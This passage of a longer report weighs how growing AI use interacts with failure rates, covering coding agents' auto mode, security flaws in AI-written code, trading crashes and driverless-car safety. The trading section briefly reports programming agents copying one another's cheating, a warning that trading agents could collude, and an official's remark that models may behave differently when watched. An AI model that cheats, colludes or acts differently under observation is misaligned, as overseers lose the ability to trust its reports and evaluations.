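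Garner Health is the closest thing to an example. According to Vorwerck, the teams handling the company's core intellectual property had been the most sceptical about letting agents skip permission requests. After auto mode arrived, they learned to adjust its strictness for their work. The safeguard appears to have allowed agents to be used for more valuable work, but the evidence is one anecdote in a vendor's marketing.

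Agents are also spreading beyond programming. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's February study, and Anthropic expects higher-risk uses to grow as other industries adopt agents. OpenAI says people doing other kinds of office work make up about a fifth of Codex users, and their number is growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. Much of their output is reports and spreadsheets, where mistakes may do less harm than in code for a live service.

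None of these sources tracks the same users over time and records the most valuable thing their agents could damage. Companies could do this by listing, every few months, what each agent's access tokens allow it to change. If auto mode cuts serious harm 2.6-fold and use grows by 25 per cent, the average stakes would have to rise about 2.1-fold to cancel the gain. Moving an agent from a test copy to a live customer database could raise the stakes by far more than that.

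## AI-written code: more output and the defects in it

An agent can also do harm after it has finished, through mistakes in the code it leaves behind. The number of defects that reach users is

defects shipped = lines of code × defects per line × share that escapes review

In H = N × p × s, the volume is the number of lines of code, and the failure rate is the number of defects per line multiplied by the share that reviewers miss. If a team writes 100,000 lines with five defects in every thousand, and reviewers miss two in five of them, 200 defects reach users. Most of the research concerns vulnerabilities, which are defects that an attacker can exploit.

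### How much code AI writes

According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic stated in a securities filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. AI Brief's *Claude now writes more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code* (2026) reports that in May the typical engineer merged (added to the shared codebase) eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If both figures measured the same thing, output per engineer would have grown more than fivefold within a few months. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since a few engineers who run dozens of agents can raise the average without changing the typical engineer's output.

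AI's share of the code also depends on what counts as code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put AI's earlier share at about half of Anthropic's merged lines, but closer to 90 per cent of all useful code, including scripts run only once. Google reports that agents generate 75 per cent of its new code.

Developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, made 34.3 billion commits (saved sets of changes) in the year to September 2026, up from 12.9 billion the year before, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). Agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March, and their share of the total rose from 17 per cent to more than 40 per cent. These figures imply that pull requests not attributed to agents also increased, from roughly 90 million in March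 to as many as 165 million in September. Some of those came from agents that GitHub did not detect, but agents don't seem to have simply replaced human drafts.

Agents account for a smaller share of changes to critical open-source software, but that share is rising quickly too. AI World (2026) examined a million critical open-source projects and found that agents co-authored 10 per cent of pull requests in May 2026, up from 2 per cent the previous October. The number of these co-authored pull requests grew sixfold between September and March.

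### Why lines are a poor measure

A defect does harm only if somebody runs the code. A 10,000-line script that one analyst uses once and deletes puts hardly anyone at risk, while a 50-line change to a widely used encryption library can affect millions of people. Much AI-written code may carry little risk, like the script. In Anthropic's survey of its own staff, 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude was work that nobody would have done otherwise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions but could not determine whether people used the resulting code or threw it away. It estimated that the average session's work became 27 per cent more valuable between October 2025 and April 2026, which suggests that the stakes may be rising too.

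Measuring defects per line can also be misleading when the code is in use. If an agent takes 300 lines to build a feature that a person would write in 100, and makes half as many mistakes per line, the feature contains 50 per cent more mistakes even though the rate per line has improved.

### Security tests of generated code

The most recent tests show that coding agents copy flaws from the code around them. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed a security-critical piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to rewrite it. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Across five leading models, the share of secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91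 to 42 per cent. The difference was only about 8 points when agents wrote a new web application and the existing code was just a neighbouring example they did not need.

Defects per line therefore depend partly on the defects already there. Suppose that GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on such tasks rises in a straight line from 9 per cent when all the surrounding code is secure to 58 per cent when all of it is insecure. If its code gradually replaced all the similar code in a project, and nobody repaired anything, the insecure share would settle at about 18 per cent (0.09 ÷ (1 − 0.49)). Copying would double the failure rate but would not increase it indefinitely. Repairing an old flaw would also prevent some new ones, because the model could no longer copy it.

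Agents often write insecure code when the user doesn't mention security. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 programming tasks whose instructions described only what the software should do. Six leading models produced working code for 74 to 91 per cent of the tasks, but the highest share of tasks for which any model's code was both working and secure was 25 per cent, achieved by Claude Fable 5. The tasks come from places where programmers had already made a serious mistake, and the selection favoured difficult cases, so the results can't be used to estimate how much of all AI-written code is insecure.

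Wu, Ge and colleagues retested four models after adding one sentence that asked for secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 25 to 46 per cent, and two of the other three models improved almost as much. Much of the problem is therefore that agents do not apply what they know unless asked. The reminder helped little with flaws that depend on an unstated policy, such as which data a user may see.

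Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, gave 32 models the same 119 short tasks, 100 times each, and counted the programs that worked but failed a security test. For OpenAI's main models, the share of such programs fell from about 31 per cent with GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to about 10 per cent with GPT-5 in 2025, and was 13 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

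The share of programs that worked but were insecure barely changed for Google's models, from about 31 per cent with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 28 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But 94 per cent of the newer model's programs worked, compared with 69 per cent of the older one's, so the insecure share of working programs, the ones people are likely to ship, fell from about 44 to 30 per cent. Some flaws became hardly less common in any model family. For example, nearly all models still write code that lets an attacker forge entries in a program's log.

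Cheaper models were usually no safer than more expensive ones, and sometimes less safe. GPT-5.6 Luna, whose use rose sharply during OpenAI's summer discount, produced working but insecure programs about 19 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for Sol. A price cut that moves work from Sol to Luna can therefore raise the average defect rate even if neither model changes.

Older results are mainly of historical interest. An early study of GitHub Copilot found that about 40 per cent of the programs it wrote for security-relevant tasks were vulnerable. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites another test in which 45 per cent of samples failed and newer models did no better than older ones. The lack of progress no longer holds for at least some model families, which have improved since GPT-4o.

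### Agents in real projects

Tests use tasks where mistakes are likely, so they are a poor guide to how AI compares with people in everyday work. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents with 4,027 from people, all from public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. A search for suspicious patterns, such as passwords written into the code, found at least one in 2.9 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 4.6 per cent of the human ones. If those rates measured real vulnerabilities, AI could produce about 1.6 times as many pull requests as people had before it produced as many vulnerable ones.

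The agents differed more from one another than from people. Projects undid 6.1 per cent of the merged changes from OpenAI's Codex within 90 days, 14.5 per cent of those from Devin and 11.5 per cent of those from people. Kraishan notes that people may give agents easier and better-defined tasks, which would make the agents' results look better. Pattern searches also miss flaws that depend on context, which are the flaws that agents handle worst in the security tests.

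In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) followed software projects before and after they adopted a coding agent, and compared them with similar projects that had not adopted one. They counted warnings from a program that inspects code for likely faults, and measured the code's complexity, meaning how hard it was to follow. In 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, the number of lines added each month rose by 77 per cent, warnings by 18 per cent and complexity by 35 per cent. In 117 projects that already used AI in their code editors, output did not clearly rise, but complexity increased by 43 per cent. Part of that increase began before the projects adopted agents, so the agents may not have caused all of it.

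How a team sets up its agents may also matter. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these projects and found that complexity had risen by 53 per cent where teams had stored no instructions for AI tools with their code, and by 27 per cent where they had. The instructions may have helped, but careful teams are also more likely to write them.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the AI code editor Cursor, provides the clearest evidence that the volume of code matters more than the defect rate. It compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 that did not. Warnings rose by 30 per cent and complexity by 42 per cent in the projects that adopted it. In a further analysis that adjusted for codebase size, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, so the projects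 had more warnings mainly because they had more code. Complexity was still 9 per cent higher than expected.

He et al. also found that projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but that the gain disappeared after two months, partly because accumulated warnings and complexity slowed later work. Agents have improved a great deal since then and may cope better with messy code, so these problems may now slow work less.

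### How far defects per line must fall

For each measured increase in output, the table shows how far the defect rate would have to fall to keep the number of defects that get past review the same, assuming reviewers let the same share through.

| Measure of output | Growth | Fall in defect rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Code per Anthropic engineer, 2024 to third quarter of 2026 | 45-fold | 98% |
| Agent-drafted pull requests on GitHub, March to September 2026 | 6-fold | 83% |
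| Merged pull requests on GitHub, over two years | 3.2-fold | 69% |
| Commits on GitHub, over one year | 2.7-fold | 62% |
| Lines added in projects new to AI | 1.8-fold | 43% |

Working but insecure programs fell by about 57 per cent from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol, which would offset 2.3-fold growth in output. That is more than the growth in the last row but slightly less than a year's growth in commits. With 45-fold growth, total defects would still be about 19 times as high.

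This comparison should start from the human defect rate, not GPT-4o's, because people wrote most of the code in 2024. At Anthropic, AI's share of merged code was in the low single digits, in percent, before February 2025. If AI now made a tenth as many mistakes per line as Anthropic's engineers did in 2024, 45-fold growth in code would still produce 4.5 times as many defects. None of the studies shows an advantage close to tenfold, though none measured Anthropic's own code.

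The 98 per cent figure is also an extreme case, because it comes from one AI company with unlimited access to its own models, and much of the new code may be tests, experiments and internal tools. The growth in merged pull requests is probably a better guide for the software that most people depend on. A fall of 69 per cent over two years is hard to achieve, but some model families have come fairly close to that pace.

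### Reviewers with the same number of hours

The figures in the table hold only if reviewers catch the same share of defects as output grows, but reviewers have no more time than before. Suppose the team in the opening example can carefully read 100,000 lines a month and catches 60 per cent of the defects in what it reads. If output grows tenfold at the same defect rate and the extra code goes out unread, the code contains 5,000 defects and the team still catches only 300. The number that reach users rises from 200 to 4,700, more than 23-fold. To keep that number at 200, defects per line would have to fall by 96 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if review kept up with output.

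The damage from weaker review is limited, because a team can at worst miss every defect. On top of any increase from growth in output, this would multiply the number of missed defects by 2.5 for a team that used to miss 40 per cent, and by 20 for a team that used to miss only 5 per cent. The risk of a large increase is therefore greatest in careful organisations, such as those that write software for banks or hospitals, if they let output outgrow review.

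Engineers who write less code can spend more time reviewing it, but the increase is limited. Someone who used to spend a fifth of the workday on review can spend at most five times as long.

Agents' pull requests can also be harder to review. Rojas reports that 87 per cent of agent-drafted pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79 per cent of the others. In Kraishan's data, the median pull request changed 495 lines for Claude Code and 52 for people. Claude Code's requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for other agents, probably because they were much longer. Kraishan expects human attention to become the scarce resource as agents produce more.

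AI reviewers do not have this limit, since a company can run more of them as output grows. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to check vulnerable code that the agents had written themselves, they identified the flaw 70 per cent of the time. If they then fixed every flaw they found, the number left would fall by 70 per cent, enough to offset a 3.3-fold increase in output. But the test covered only vulnerable code, so it does not show how often the agents would raise false alarms about sound code. Many false alarms would use up the human attention that AI review was supposed to save.

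A different model may catch some of the remaining flaws. In the tests by Wu, Ge and colleagues, the best of the six models wrote secure code for 25 per cent of the tasks, while at least one of the six did so for 44 per cent. None wrote secure code for the other 56 per cent. Avoiding a flaw is not quite the same as spotting it in someone else's code, but these shared failures suggest that even several AI reviewers together would miss many flaws.

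### Repairing old code

Programs written years ago still contain many undiscovered flaws, so new code is only part of the risk. AI can reduce the total by finding and fixing these flaws, even while it adds new ones. Fixing broken code made up 26 per cent of the Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's study. This share fell from 33 to 19 per cent over seven months as people gave the agent more work of other kinds. The study does not separate old bugs from those an agent had recently introduced.

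AI repairs are often incomplete. *SecProbe* (2026) gave agents 353 pieces of vulnerable software, and no combination of model and tools fully repaired more than 30 per cent of them. Most still made partial progress, and the software's average score rose from 44.5 out of 100 to between 51 and 76. Repairs can also add flaws. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) scanned 675 AI-written changes that dealt with security. The most common new weakness was a text-search pattern that an attacker can exploit to make a program extremely slow.

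Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software has certain properties, offers a stronger guarantee than repair and testing. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it found. Such proofs used to take far too much work for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Because thousands of programs may use the same library, one proof can remove a risk from all of them, and the number of proofs, unlike the amount of human review, can grow with AI output.

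A proof covers only the property someone has stated. One of the new proofs shows that certain single-threaded test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Memory errors are the flaws that agents already avoid most often. In tests by Wu, Ge and colleagues, agents wrote working and secure code for 34 per cent of tasks involving memory errors, but for less than 1 per cent of tasks where the danger was revealing private information. To prove that a program never reveals private data, someone must first write down which data is private and who may see it, and the agents missed this step. Formal verification could therefore remove many old flaws in shared libraries and still leave the most typical mistakes in AI-written applications.

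### More flaws or better search

A rise in reported vulnerabilities could mean that software has more flaws or that people have become better at finding them. Suppose the world's software contains 10,000 undiscovered flaws and researchers find 5 per cent of them each year, which gives 500 reports. Reports double to 1,000 if AI tools raise the discovery rate to 10 per cent, but they also double if new code raises the number of flaws to 20,000. At the end of the year, 9,000 flaws remain in the first case and 19,000 in the second, so software can become either safer or more dangerous with the same rise in reports.

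The age of the flaws would help show whether reports are rising because of better search or because of more new flaws. If most of the additional reports concern code from before 2025, better search is the likelier cause, and reports should eventually decline as researchers run out of old flaws to find. If most concern recent code, new flaws are probably accumulating. Better search can cause an alarming rise in reports for several years, and it is also dangerous for a while because attackers can use the same tools on unpatched software.

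Counting the vulnerabilities that came from AI-written code is difficult because a researcher has to find the change that introduced each flaw and then establish who wrote it. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which studies AI's part in fixing published vulnerabilities, warns against treating a project's use of an agent as proof that the agent wrote a particular change. Many agents leave no trace, so any count of traced cases is likely to be too low. The count will also rise as AI writes more code, even if AI makes no more mistakes than people.

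Invalid bug reports also distort the totals. AI World notes that open-source maintainers now receive more reports of bugs that do not exist. Each report takes time to rule out, and the people who check them often also review new code.

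## Algorithmic trading and market instability

Software took over much of the routine work of stock trading well before AI agents existed. A pension fund that wanted 30,000 IBM shares used to hire a broker, who might buy a few at a time on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) to avoid pushing up the price. A program can do the same job by splitting the order into small pieces. Other programs act as dealers, offering to buy and sell the same share all day and earning the difference between the two prices, called the spread. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) cites estimates that algorithms accounted for about a third of US trading volume, up from almost nothing ten years earlier, and would reach perhaps half by 2010.

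Electronic messages (orders, cancellations and trade reports) grew even faster than trading. For the average large company on the NYSE, they rose from about 35 a minute in early 2001 to 250 at the end of 2005. The value of shares traded per message fell from about $7,000 to $1,100, largely because programs placed and cancelled many orders without trading.

### Cheaper trades

A market is liquid if people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Liquidity improved as algorithms spread, but the two trends could have had separate causes. A change at the NYSE allowed Hendershott and colleagues to test whether algorithms improved liquidity. Dealers on the exchange floor used to publish the best available prices for each stock by hand. In early 2003 the exchange began to publish them automatically, starting with some stocks and adding others over several months. Algorithms got faster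 information about the stocks that had switched and became more active in them, so the researchers could compare those stocks with the ones that had not yet switched.

Spreads on large companies' shares narrowed after the switch. If a spread falls from five cents to three, an investor who buys 1,000 shares and later sells them saves $20. Small companies' spreads showed no significant change, though the test was weaker for them. The firms that supplied liquidity also earned more, perhaps because few of them had good algorithms yet, so investors did not receive the whole benefit. The 2011 version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011), also concluded that algorithms improve liquidity.

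The data end in 2005 and describe ordinary trading days. Individual trades became cheaper on those days, with no sign that they became more likely to go wrong. The new danger came from many programs trading at once.

### Crowded strategies in August 2007

Quantitative hedge funds use statistical models to buy some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so that a general rise or fall in the market should have little effect on their returns. From 7 to 9 August 2007, many of them had losses far larger than any in their records, although the market as a whole moved little on the first two days. The press reported that some of the most consistently profitable funds lost 5 to 30 per cent that month.

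*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) gives a tentative explanation for quantitative hedge funds' losses that month, since the funds keep their trades secret. At least one large fund probably had to close its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on loans. Its trades lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of shares they had bet against. Those funds lost money and cut their own positions to limit risk, which moved prices further in the same direction. Prices rebounded strongly on 10 August, but funds that had already cut back missed part of the recovery.

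This could have happened even if every fund's model was working correctly. Competition had reduced the profit on each dollar of positions, and funds had borrowed more to keep up their returns. A fund with $8 of positions for every $1 of its investors' money loses 24 per cent of that money when the positions lose 3 per cent. Firms that normally buy when others are selling also seem to have pulled back. Khandani and Lo (2010) simulated a dealer's strategy and found that it was profitable before and after that week but lost heavily during it. They took this as a sign that dealers had suddenly begun withdrawing money on 8 August.

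As with wrong payments, correlation makes the total vary more, but in a market the harm also jumps once sales exceed what dealers can absorb. Suppose 100 firms each sell 1,000 contracts on one trading day in 100, and dealers can absorb 6,000 contracts a day before the price falls sharply. Average sales are 1,000 contracts a day whether or not the firms act independently. If they do, their sales exceed the dealers' limit about once in 56 years. If they all respond to the same signal, they sell 100,000 contracts in a single day two or three times a year.

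### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then regained almost all of the loss in the next fifteen. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, note that no economic news could explain it. That autumn, the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint account, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in another study called *The Flash Crash*, along with their own analysis of trading records.

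Prices were already volatile that afternoon and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company's selling algorithm was set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and resell within a fraction of a second, were among the first buyers. They avoid holding large positions, so they soon began to sell, often to one another. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds, roughly half of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

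This trading made the mutual fund's algorithm sell faster, a feedback loop that *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies in the regulators' account. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the algorithm must sell 900 in the next under the 9 per cent rule. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves until volume reaches 30,000 a minute, it must sell 2,700, even though no new buyer has arrived. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

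By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's safety system then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, though traders could still place and cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover.

Individual shares fell further. Some traders had bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. Many firms' programs were set to stop trading when prices looked abnormal, and many stopped at about the same time. Some sell orders could then be filled only at "stub quotes", which are offers far from the market price that dealers post because they must always quote something. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. More than 20,000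 trades across more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their level at 2:40 p.m.

The exchanges later cancelled only trades more than 60 per cent away from a reference price. If a customer's shares were worth $4,000 at the reference price, the exchanges would have cancelled a sale for $1,500 but let a sale for $1,700 stand.

### The dispute over the cause

Kirilenko and colleagues found that dealers held only a small fraction of the 75,000 contracts the mutual fund was trying to sell. The 16 most active accounts, which they classify as high-frequency traders, never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and slower dealers never held more than 1,500. High-frequency traders' share of trading fell from 34 per cent on the previous three days to 29 per cent, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded at least two thirds more contracts than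 usual. Because they were not willing to hold more contracts, the high volume gave a false impression of liquidity.

The relationship between these traders' purchases and price changes was the same during the crash as on the days before. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts while the price fell further. In a 2011 version of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that the traders had not triggered the crash but that their responses had made it worse. They could have made it worse without changing their behavior, because trading that is harmless on a normal day can do damage when there are few buyers. Testing one of these programs on ordinary days would therefore have revealed no fault.

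In 2015, the US government charged the London trader Navinder Sarao with "spoofing", which means placing orders to mislead others, with no intention of trading. Peterson (2015), in *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"*, puts his alleged profits at $40 million. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* (2015) quotes the CFTC's head of enforcement as saying that Sarao was "at least significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that helped cause the crash.

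Aldrich and colleagues considered this highly unlikely. They examined every order in the E-mini market, including those that never led to a trade, and found that a surplus of sell orders far from the current price, like those Sarao allegedly placed, had little or no effect on later prices. The regulators' original explanation fitted the data. Aldrich and colleagues could not rule out that some program had reacted to Sarao's orders, because nobody outside the trading firms knows how their programs worked.

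They also found that reports of some share trades arrived later and later as the crash began. The recovery started soon after the delay reached 90 seconds and the late reports began to carry a warning label. The delays may have frightened traders away, or the rush of trading may have caused the delays.

A third paper, *The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019), points to a breakdown in trading between markets. Normally, traders who see the same stock at two prices buy it where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, so a large seller in one market indirectly reaches buyers in the others. According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices in different markets stopped matching just before the crash, and the first stocks affected were the first to crash. A seller would then have had only the buyers in its own market.

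Speed probably made the fall deeper. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2012) compares five crashes with the price falls that a standard formula predicts from the amount sold. The 2010 fall was larger than predicted and the 1929 fall was smaller, a difference the paper attributes partly to slower selling in 1929. These explanations are mostly compatible, since all but the spoofing theory involve a sale too large for the available buyers to absorb. But they concern a single afternoon, which can't be repeated to test them.

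### Knight Capital

Many programs contributed to the flash crash, but a single fault caused the failure at the broker Knight Capital, which accounted for about 10 per cent of trading in US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how, in late July 2012, a technician installed new trading software on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that switched the function on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that the old function used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the function.

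On 1 August, the eighth server therefore kept buying and selling long after it had filled customers' orders. It made 4 million trades from 212 orders in about 45 minutes, involving 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million. The average loss was only about $115 per trade, but the server made nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the loss brought Knight close to bankruptcy.

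Knight had several chances to stop the trading. Its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the faulty function before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. Senior staff saw the position growing but could not quickly tell where it came from. If the loss grew evenly, an automatic stop after one minute would have kept it to about $10 million.

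### Pauses, price bands and risk checks

After the flash crash, US regulators added protections for individual stocks. Market-wide circuit breakers already existed, but the fall on 6 May did not trigger them. The new rule paused trading for five minutes in any covered stock whose price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five minutes (regulators' conclusions, reprinted on the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010). It applied to S&P 500 companies from June 2010 and to about 1,000 large companies and some funds from September. The SEC also considered price bands, which US exchanges later adopted. Bands block trades outside a set range, such as the sale of Accenture shares for one cent, but let trading continue within it.

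The regulators also warned about firms pausing their own trading programs when prices look strange. This protects the firm, and one withdrawal may do little harm. But if many firms withdraw together, buyers disappear while other people's sell orders keep arriving. A pause by the exchange stops buying and selling at the same time, which gives buyers a chance to return.

These measures are less suited to Knight's fault, because the main problem was the number of trades. The price moved by more than 10 per cent in only 37 of the 154 stocks, and a move spread over 45 minutes may never reach 10 per cent within any five-minute period. An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 addressed the problem more directly. It requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, and orders above preset financial limits, before they reach the market. The rule was already in force when the fault occurred,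 and the SEC found that Knight had broken it.

Sudden crashes continued. In 2013, US share prices dropped after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. US government bond prices jumped and fell back in October 2014, the pound plunged in October 2016, and INSEAD Knowledge mentions several flash crashes in 2019. Pauses in US share trading do not cover bonds or currencies. These examples do not show whether crashes have become less harmful, because they do not include traders' losses or the number of crashes the pauses prevented.

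### Small daily savings and rare large losses

The narrower spreads probably saved investors more than these failures cost them. Aldrich and colleagues note that trading in the E-mini alone often exceeded $200 billion a day. If algorithms saved traders 0.01 per cent of that, they would save $20 million a day, which would add up to Knight's entire loss in 23 days. The true saving in that market may differ, because Hendershott and colleagues studied shares, not futures. Some of the saving is a transfer from dealers to investors.

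Most of the paper losses in the flash crash lasted less than half an hour. A person who sold at the bottom lost money, but the buyer gained it, so adding up the sellers' losses would overstate the harm to society. The crash also damaged confidence in the market, and that harm is harder to measure.

A wide spread is a cost of trading even when nothing goes wrong, so H = N × p × s does not include it. The harm from failures alone may well have risen, because a broker with human traders could not have made 4 million unwanted trades in 45 minutes. The evidence that total costs have risen is much weaker. Rare large losses seem to have replaced small costs on every trade. This judgement is based on only a few decades of trading, and one crash that did not reverse could change it.

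### AI agents in the market

Older trading programs follow rules or narrow statistical models that each firm designs, whereas many firms may build their AI agents on the same few general models. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said agents that "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers" could amplify volatility when markets are under stress (quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). A false news report like the one in 2013 could be such a trigger.

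Other officials have since given similar warnings. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, added that trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) describes the committee's November assessment, which examined how agents at different institutions might interact or react to similar information.

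These are warnings about what could happen, and experiments are still at an early stage. A committee of British MPs had accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank replied that it was running simulations focused on herding, in which traders copy one another or react alike. The Hong Kong Economic Journal (2026) reports that its partners are the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and Germany's Bundesbank, and that Breeden compared AI models to teenagers who behave differently when someone is watching. If models do behave this way, staying calm in a simulation would be weak evidence that they would stay calm in a real crash. The programming agents in Vaid's experiments did copy one another's cheating, but they had no money at stake and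 no prices to react to.

The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20 countries, is more worried about cyberattacks than about trading. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) reported in June that the board wanted financial firms to create safeguards against AI risks. Martin's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (2026) reports that the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, used that phrase in August to describe the cyber risk from advanced AI. Bailey also asked firms to prepare for disruptions to shared technology that hit many of them at once. Such a disruption could stop many trading programs together, as firms' own trading pauses did in the 2010 flash crash.

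According to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026), the Bank is considering market-wide circuit breakers or "kill switches" for faulty AI models, and Bailey, its governor, has called for a kill switch before regulation arrives. A switch could have ended Knight's trading within seconds. Using one on a model that many firms share would be riskier. If agents running on that model supplied 40 per cent of the buy orders for a stock, switching them off would remove those orders at once, so the exchange might also have to pause everyone else's trading.

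## When AI replaces riskier human work

When an AI system takes over a task, it adds its own failures but removes those of the person who used to do it. Let R be the number of tasks it takes over and M the number that are new use. People fail at a rate p_h and the AI at a rate p_a. If every failure does the same average harm s, total harm changes by

s × [M × p_a − R × (p_h − p_a)]

Total harm therefore falls as long as

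M ÷ R < (p_h ÷ p_a) − 1

If the AI fails 80 per cent less often than people, p_h ÷ p_a is 5, and new use can reach four times the replaced use before total harm rises. If it fails only 10 per cent less often, new use can reach 11 per cent of the replaced use. In the invoice example, clerks made errors three times as often as the better AI system, which took over 19,000 invoices from them. The company could add up to 38,000 new invoices before total failures exceeded the clerks' 57 failures.

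Driverless cars are the best test of this formula, because governments have long recorded how often human drivers crash.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused an injury, 82 per cent fewer that set off an airbag and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

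*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent study of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The table gives crashes per million miles, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the reductions. The intervals in the two Waymo rows are approximate, calculated from Waymo's crash counts, and allow only for chance variation in those counts.

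| Comparison | Driverless | Human | Reduction | Break-even ratio of new to replaced miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) | 4.6 |
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) | 18 |
| Teoh and colleagues, crashes worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) | 2.1 |
| Teoh and colleagues, injury crashes | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) | 4.3 |

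The figure for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. With so few crashes, the break-even ratio could be anywhere from about 6 to more than 90. The Waymo count could also rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown until it obtains the report.

People outside the cars benefited too, unlike the pedestrians in Peltzman's study. Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 86 per cent fewer that injured a cyclist. Teoh and colleagues had too few such crashes to confirm either figure.

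Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious errors by other drivers. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40 per cent less often. Part of p_a therefore comes from human error, and it should shrink if driverless cars replace more of the drivers who hit them.

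### Which human drivers to compare

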